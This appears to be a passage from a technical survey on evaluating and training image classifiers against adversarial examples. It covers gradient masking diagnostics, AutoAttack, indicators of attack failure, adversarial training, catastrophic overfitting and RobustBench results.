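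In the rounding example, suppose the loss rises by 2 per unit of the rounded pixel. Backpropagation multiplies this by the slope of rounding, which is 0, and gets 0. With the stand-in, the slope is 1 and the result is 2, so PGD raises the pixel until it crosses 0.65 and the model's input changes. The forward pass still has to use the real step. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. Because the gradient is only approximate, the attack may also need more steps.

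For a randomised model, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If four draws give slopes of 3, −2, 2 and −1 for a pixel, the average is 0.5, so raising the pixel's value raises the loss on average, even though it lowers the loss in two of the draws. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defence, dismissed an attack on many draws as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under its own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce that accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

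When a defence is hard to differentiate through because it runs a long computation, a change of variables can avoid the problem. Suppose the defence replaces every image with the nearest one that a generator can produce. The attacker can search among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged, and never has to differentiate through the defence. Defense-GAN's version is imperfect and alters these images, so this attack failed in practice. Athalye and colleagues instead attacked it using a smooth stand-in for the defence, and succeeded 45% of the time.

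In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one of very limited use, because existing attacks and their default settings suit existing defences.

### A diagnostic procedure

The following checks draw on the symptoms listed by Athalye and colleagues and the checklist of Carlini and colleagues.

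1. **Remove the budget.** A budget of half the pixel range lets the attacker turn every image the same grey, so with ten equally common classes accuracy cannot exceed 10%. With the full range, it should reach zero. This test should start from the original image, because a random start over the full range destroys the picture without any help from the gradient.
2. **Add steps and restarts.** Doubling the number of steps should barely change the result. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack had not finished.
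3. **Compare PGD with weaker attacks.** It should beat FGSM, random noise, transferred examples and attacks that use only the model's outputs. There should also be very few individual images on which a weaker attack succeeds and PGD fails.
4. **Plot the loss along the path.** It should rise and then level off. A flat line suggests a missing gradient, and a jagged one suggests randomness or steps that are too large.

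*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applied checks like these to published models. One model, trained with adversarial interpolation, kept some accuracy even when the attack had an unlimited budget. Its designers had reported 68.7% robust accuracy, but Croce and Hein's attacks lowered it to 36.5%.

A model can pass every check and still be less robust than PGD suggests. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a defence with 44.8% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 76.8% under one step and 70.1% on transferred examples. Allowing unlimited perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, and testing 100,000 random points around each image that PGD had failed to fool produced no errors. These checks ruled out severe gradient masking, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 39.4%, so PGD's estimate was more than five points too high. Carlini and colleagues warn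 that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some of the strongest defences do not satisfy every item.

### Reading a table of results

In this invented example, a paper reports 61% robust accuracy for a ten-class image classifier under an L∞ budget of 8/255. An evaluator runs the checks, counting an attack as successful only if the model gives a wrong label ten times out of ten, and gets these results.

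| Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 90% |
| PGD, unlimited budget, 200 steps | 31% |
| PGD, 20 steps, one start | 62% |
| PGD, 200 steps, one start | 61% |
| PGD, 200 steps, ten starts | 52% |
| FGSM | 55% |
| Examples transferred from an ordinary network | 38% |

The attack with no limit on perturbation size should have reduced accuracy to zero, but it didn't. Adding steps barely changes accuracy, so the attack isn't too short. Adding starting points, however, lowers accuracy by nine points. A single step lowers accuracy more than 200 steps from one start, and examples transferred from another model lower it more than either. The transferred examples alone prove that robust accuracy is at most 38%.

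The evaluator looks at the gradients to find the cause. None is zero, and dividing the logits by 100 leaves PGD at 61%, which rules out saturation. The loss goes up and down along the path. When the evaluator computes the gradient twice for the same image, the results have a cosine similarity of only 0.1.

The attack is weak because the model randomly shifts each image by a few pixels before classifying it, so each PGD step follows the gradient for a shift that the model is unlikely to repeat. When the evaluator averages the gradient over 30 random shifts at each step, the model's accuracy under attack falls to 4%.

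### AutoAttack

Few authors test their own defences this thoroughly. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that everyone could run the same strong test without choosing any settings. It combines four attacks and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. The last column shows the largest gap, on any one model, between each attack and the best of the four.

| Component | How it searches | Largest shortfall |
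|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size, one run | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | The same, once for each of nine wrong classes | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 59 points |
| Square attack | Random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients | 70 points |

Croce and Hein chose attacks that fail for different reasons. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under targeted DLR. Another used k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off, so the loss changes very abruptly. FAB did not fool this model on any image, but Square attack lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. All four attacks together reduced its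 accuracy to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% its designers reported.

Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 defended models and also tested six randomised ones, three of them at two budgets. Where the randomness had a real effect, they averaged each gradient over 20 computations and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the boundary that random variation makes them fail. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised models, and by more than 10 points in seven. Among the original 49, eight lost over 30 points, and one MNIST model fell from 64.3% to zero. Only one of the 49 did no worse than reported. Its accuracy was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which its designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

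Even Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network showed a mild sign of masking. Its accuracy was 88.6% under Square attack, compared with 90.6% under each version of Auto-PGD.

### Why a standard set of attacks can miss

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its attacks are fixed, so they don't account for how a new defence works, and evaluators who try to adapt their attacks to a defence often do it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences they re-examined. The defences came from major conferences, and nearly all had been published with an adaptive evaluation.

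Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. The original evaluators had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler, close to ordinary gradient steps on the whole defence with a better loss. The team chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not mean that every published defence fails. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

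### Six indicators of a failed attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates the work of noticing that an attack has gone wrong. It defines six failures, each with a measurement that detects it and a way to fix it.

| Failure | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or numerically unstable | It has zero length, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth stand-in or attack the logits |
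| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The loss varies by at least 10% on average at points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
| The attack throws away a success | The last point has the right label but an earlier one did not | Return the best point |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
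| The attack targets the wrong model | The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack gets stuck | An unlimited budget does not produce an error | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks for the first two failures on about ten images before running the full attack, because either would make the run pointless. The evaluator checks for the next three after the attack, and for the last when the attack still fails without any other explanation. Pintor and colleagues found the third failure in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks.

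They applied the repairs to published defences, using 100 test images for each. Earlier researchers had already broken most of these defences. The table gives robust accuracy for five of them.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
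| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Attack detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

In the first three rows, neither version of Auto-PGD comes close to the repaired attack. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without averaging over randomness, and for JPEG compression they attacked the undefended network and transferred the examples. The figures therefore show how standard attacks perform without adaptation, and they exclude Square attack's contribution. In the last row, DLR fails because the model gives unusual inputs nearly equal scores for every class, so the loss divides by a number close to zero.

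The indicators did not flag PGD's result on an adversarially trained network, which kept 48% accuracy. Pintor and colleagues compare the indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none. For k-winners-take-all, two indicators remained active even after the repairs to the attack, so the measured accuracy of 9% is probably still too high.

The sixth indicator is harder to interpret. When Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six recent robust models with no limit on perturbation size, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images tested for each model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the attack can get stuck somewhere in the space of images, but not that it also gets stuck within 8/255 of the original image, where the published figures apply.

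### What the path of an attack reveals

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examines whether the loss along the path, which can expose a weak attack, can also measure how robust a model is. Durgule recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the networks' accuracy under L∞ attacks with three restarts.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
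|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks had almost the same average loss curves, with final values only 0.05 apart, although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish levels of robustness. However, the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the networks kept similar accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar curves. They would support the conclusion only if they stayed similar at a budget of 0.2.

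Unsteady gradient directions are not enough to prove gradient masking. At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was the more robust of the two.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong label separated the networks best. The ordinary network mislabeled most images at the first step, while the network trained at 0.2 labeled many correctly through all 20 steps. This measure agrees with robust accuracy partly by construction, because robust accuracy counts the images that stay correctly labeled through every step.

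### Robustness or harder optimisation?

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, report a network that seems to gain robustness from its unsteady gradients. They trained image classifiers by trial and error, rewarding the network when it picked the correct label. Half of the time, it picked a label at random. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under L2 PGD with a budget of 7, while an ordinary one kept 5%. Neither network had adversarial training. The table compares the two in several tests.

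| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| L2 PGD, budget 0.5 | 53.9% | 71.2% |
| L2 PGD, budget 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| L∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| L2 examples made for the ordinary network, budget 7 | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The diagnostic procedure shows that PGD was a weak attack here. Raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 7 lowered the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy by only 15 points, even though a budget of 7 allows an average change of about 32 grey levels per value. Examples made for the ordinary network lowered the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, so its true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 8.3%. PGD gave 55.8% because it failed to find adversarial examples that exist. The network's advantage over the ordinary one also nearly disappears under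 L∞ PGD and Auto-PGD.

Zou and colleagues agree that this training makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They attribute the difficulty to small gradients that keep changing direction. The changes in direction are probably the main reason, because their L2 attack rescales each gradient to length 1. A gradient's original size therefore has no effect unless it is so small that rounding errors matter.

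They still see a practical benefit, since PGD is a common default attack. But an attacker can train an ordinary network on the same data and use adversarial examples made on it, as they did in their own transfer test. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of benefit in principle, arguing that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 35.4% under targeted Auto-PGD, compared with 21.8% for adversarial training alone. Some of this gain may be real, because it also appeared under L∞ PGD and on transferred examples. However, reinforcement learning used 2,000 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for ordinary training, and the advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100 (17.3% versus 15.9%).

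### Bounds from below

An attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates provide a lower bound, because each one proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. When the two bounds are close, they determine robust accuracy almost exactly. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with certificates for 93.32% of the test images at an L∞ budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its robust accuracy must lie between those two figures.

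Carlini and colleagues note that most methods for certifying robustness need a network designed to make the proof possible. Randomised smoothing works with more kinds of network. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A large enough majority guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the result. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this guaranteed size is typically smaller than that of perturbations people cannot see, and the method takes a lot of computation.

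A certificate also applies only to the image it was computed for. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore guaranteed for the images in that set but is only an estimate for other images.

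## Training a model on the examples the attack produces

Adversarial training attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels of the altered images. Of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied, only adversarial training and a variant of it kept the accuracy their designers had claimed.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues look for the weights that give the lowest adversarial risk:

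minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. PGD gives an approximate solution to the inner problem, and training repeats three operations for each batch of images:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run k steps of PGD on each image from a random start.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
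3. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights to lower that loss.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of 2 grey levels each, with an L∞ budget of 8. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 each, with a budget of 0.3. They ran PGD only once per image in each batch, because every image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

### Why the weights can use the gradient at the worst example

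The weight update treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. If the worst perturbation δ* is unique and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

∇_θ [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ ] = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss under a perturbation δ is wδ − δ²/2. The worst perturbation is δ* = w, so the maximum loss is w²/2, which has slope w, or 0.6 at w = 0.6. Holding δ at 0.6 and differentiating the original loss with respect to w also gives 0.6. The change in δ* as w changes does not affect this slope because the loss is flat in δ at its peak.

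The theorem guarantees less when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose their losses are 1 + w and 1 − w, where w is a model weight equal to 0. The gradient of the first loss is 1, so a training step of size 0.1 lowers w to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.9, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. Mądry and colleagues state that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it, and the two statements are not equivalent when perturbations tie.

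ReLU units also make the loss non-smooth at some points, though training is unlikely to land exactly on one. A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum, in which case the theorem applies only to a smaller region around that point. The update lowers the loss at the example PGD found, but another example within the perturbation budget may have a higher loss, and the update may even increase it. The logged training loss is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial loss, and it can fall while the model remains easy to attack.

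### The networks of Mądry and colleagues

The quality of the attack used in training made a large difference on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of the same wide network after three kinds of training, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
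| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, but it misclassified every PGD image. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can learn to recognise.

Their PGD-trained MNIST network had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. An ordinary network fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and those 3 ignored pixels below a certain brightness. When they tried building such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

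Robustness also requires a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary MNIST digits predicted the same class for every image when trained on PGD examples.

### The cost and some cheaper methods

Training with a k-step attack takes k + 1 forward and backward passes per batch, k for the attack and one for the weight update. A ten-step attack therefore takes 11 passes, compared with 1 in ordinary training. The measured difference in training time can be smaller. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports 2.34 hours to train a ResNet-18 on ten-step PGD examples and 0.57 hours to train it normally, a ratio of about four.

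Training on FGSM examples needs only two passes per update. Free-AT repeats each batch several times and uses every backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, like the version of universal adversarial training that needs less computation. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10 using the same ResNet-18 and training schedule, with no extra data. The table gives some of the results.

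| Method | Main idea | No attack | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Several steps per batch | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | Keeps a running average of the weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |
| FGSM | One step | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | One step from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Free-AT | Reuses each backward pass | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 min |
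| N-FGSM | Random start with noise beyond ε | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | Penalises gradients that differ between nearby points | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| FGSM-PGI | Starts from perturbations found earlier in training | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 min |
| NuAT | Penalises differences between outputs on clean and altered images | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. This is true when the comparison is with plain PGD, but these methods all use weight averaging, which by itself adds six points to PGD. NuAT is still a good trade-off, since it scores only 0.4 points below PGD with averaging and takes 42% of the time.

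The 37.3% for plain FGSM overstates how well the method works, because the benchmark keeps the version of the network that reached the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, and FGSM often destroys that accuracy later in training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

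Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, a single pass through the training data. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. These are the measurements on either side of the collapse:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
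|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A collapse doesn't show up in training loss, clean accuracy or FGSM accuracy, so the trainer has to run a multi-step attack on validation images after every epoch to detect it. Pan counts a collapse when accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

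A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy measured with three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the model. Starting from the original image, three such steps can change each pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the 8/255 budget. The most useful early sign was a drop in the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

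By the end of training, the network masks its gradients, so the FGSM step no longer produces adversarial examples. The network is then in effect training on ordinary images, which is consistent with the rise in clean accuracy.

Pan attributes the collapse to a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss. To test this, Pan shifted the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the way, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the drift.

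### Preventing the collapse

*SORA* (2026) lists random starts as an early remedy, followed by methods that add more noise, adapt the step size or reuse earlier perturbations. A random start alone is not reliable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the robust accuracy of FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, compared with 0.1 for PGD.

Pan's own remedy uses the running average of the weights, which changes slowly and often stays robust through a collapse. If validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, the trainer replaces the current weights with the average. This threshold lies between the largest dip in a healthy run, 6.5 points, and the smallest dip that began a collapse, 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 gave a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when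 the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

Adding the reset to a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and adversarial outputs gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. This matched PGD training with weight averaging in about half the training time. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, compared with two of four without it. The evidence is limited, because the reset was triggered in only one of its four runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

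### An upper bound on the training loss

You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss that the weights minimise. Let z be the logits for the original image, z' the logits for the altered one, p the softmax probabilities for the original image, and y the correct label written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Their quadratic upper bound (QUB) is

L_QUB = L(z) + (z' − z)·(p − y) + ¼‖z' − z‖₂²

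The first two terms are the linear estimate of the loss at z', since p − y is the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits. The last term bounds the error in that estimate. The second derivative of cross-entropy is at most ½ along any unit direction in logit space, so the error is at most ¼ of the squared distance.

In the earlier pig example, the attack changed the logits from (3, 1, 0) to (1.5, 2.5, 0). The three terms of the bound are 0.17, 0.41 and 1.125, which add up to about 1.70, while the actual loss on the attacked image is 1.37. Minimising the bound trains the network to classify the original image correctly and to keep its logits steady under attack.

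You and Lee tested a static version, which uses the bound throughout training, and a decreasing version, which gradually shifts to the usual loss. The table lists accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Usual loss | Static QUB | Decreasing QUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT (varies the step size) | 90.0% / 37.2% | 87.6% / 41.5% | 88.6% / 39.9% |
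| N-FGSM | 81.2% / 45.2% | 80.8% / 47.0% | 80.8% / 46.6% |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.5% / 48.4% | 80.5% / 48.4% | 81.6% / 48.6% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.5% / 48.3% | 80.2% / 49.9% | 82.8% / 49.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.3% / 43.3% | 71.1% / 38.5% | 72.9% / 39.3% |

The extra computation takes only 0.12 hours for N-FGSM and 0.3 hours for PGD. Some methods improve, but FGSM-PGI barely does, and FGSM-RS gets worse. You and Lee attribute the decline to the poor adversarial examples that FGSM-RS produces. The formula also depends on the quality of the attack, because it bounds the loss only at the perturbation the attack found. A worse perturbation elsewhere in the budget can have a loss above the bound.

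### The best current results

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and adds results from stronger attacks when someone finds them. It lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much later models have improved on this at the same L∞ budget of 8/255. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard network.

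| Model | Additional training images | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-34-20 (2024) | None | 86.1% | 58.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 20 million synthetic | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

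The second row is the best entry that used only the original training images. The last row is the top of the leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues have since done better with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they report 95.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.0% under AutoAttack, using 50 million synthetic images.

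Small differences at the top may not last. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered that to 73.1%.

On ImageNet, the usual L∞ limit on the perturbation is 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under attack for a model with about one billion parameters, trained on about one billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack with synthetic data and larger models.

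### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this for 186 models from RobustBench by comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

| Data and budget | Number of models | Average accuracy, no attack | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
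| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure was available for the same one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points and the other figures barely change.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, some loss is to be expected, because adversarial training discourages a network from using them. The size of the loss is not fixed, however. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in training and measured accuracy under 40-step PGD:

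| Synthetic share | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both kinds of accuracy rose by about 17 points between the first row and the third. Transformers overfit small datasets, so other networks may gain less. More data might also improve an ordinary model, so comparing the best robust models with older ordinary ones could hide a remaining loss of accuracy. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data reaches 99.5%, nearly four points above the transformer's 95.8%.

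### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to perturbations like those used in training, but its accuracy can drop abruptly when they are larger. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell sharply when perturbations went just past the training limit of 0.3. The network's brightness filters may explain the drop. A filter that ignores pixels darker than 0.4 is unaffected when an attacker brightens a black pixel by 0.3, but it responds when the attacker brightens the pixel by 0.5. One of Durgule's clothing classifiers likewise lost most of its accuracy at twice its training limit.

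Changing the norm can be just as damaging, as with the CIFAR-10 model that resisted most L∞ attacks but few L1 attacks. A trainer can include several norms or larger budgets, but only for threats they have thought of. Scale seems to help somewhat. The billion-parameter ImageNet model beat earlier models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, although it had not trained on either.

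### Whether scale and synthetic data can close the gap

The top CIFAR-10 models still lose about 20 points of accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which produced the leading WideResNet, fitted curves that relate robust accuracy to model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. It found that earlier record-holders were trained inefficiently, and that a better balance of these factors could beat them with 20% less training computation. But the curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. People reach a similar limit on these small images, because some perturbations within the budget change them so much that the original label no longer fits.

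Synthetic data may also make the benchmark easier. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that synthetic training data helped most on the test images that most resembled it. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them, though selecting that 1% requires access to the test images. Some resemblance is unavoidable, since a good generator should produce images like those in the test set. The result suggests that the leaderboard overstates how well these models would resist attacks on less familiar images, though it doesn't show that their robustness is false.
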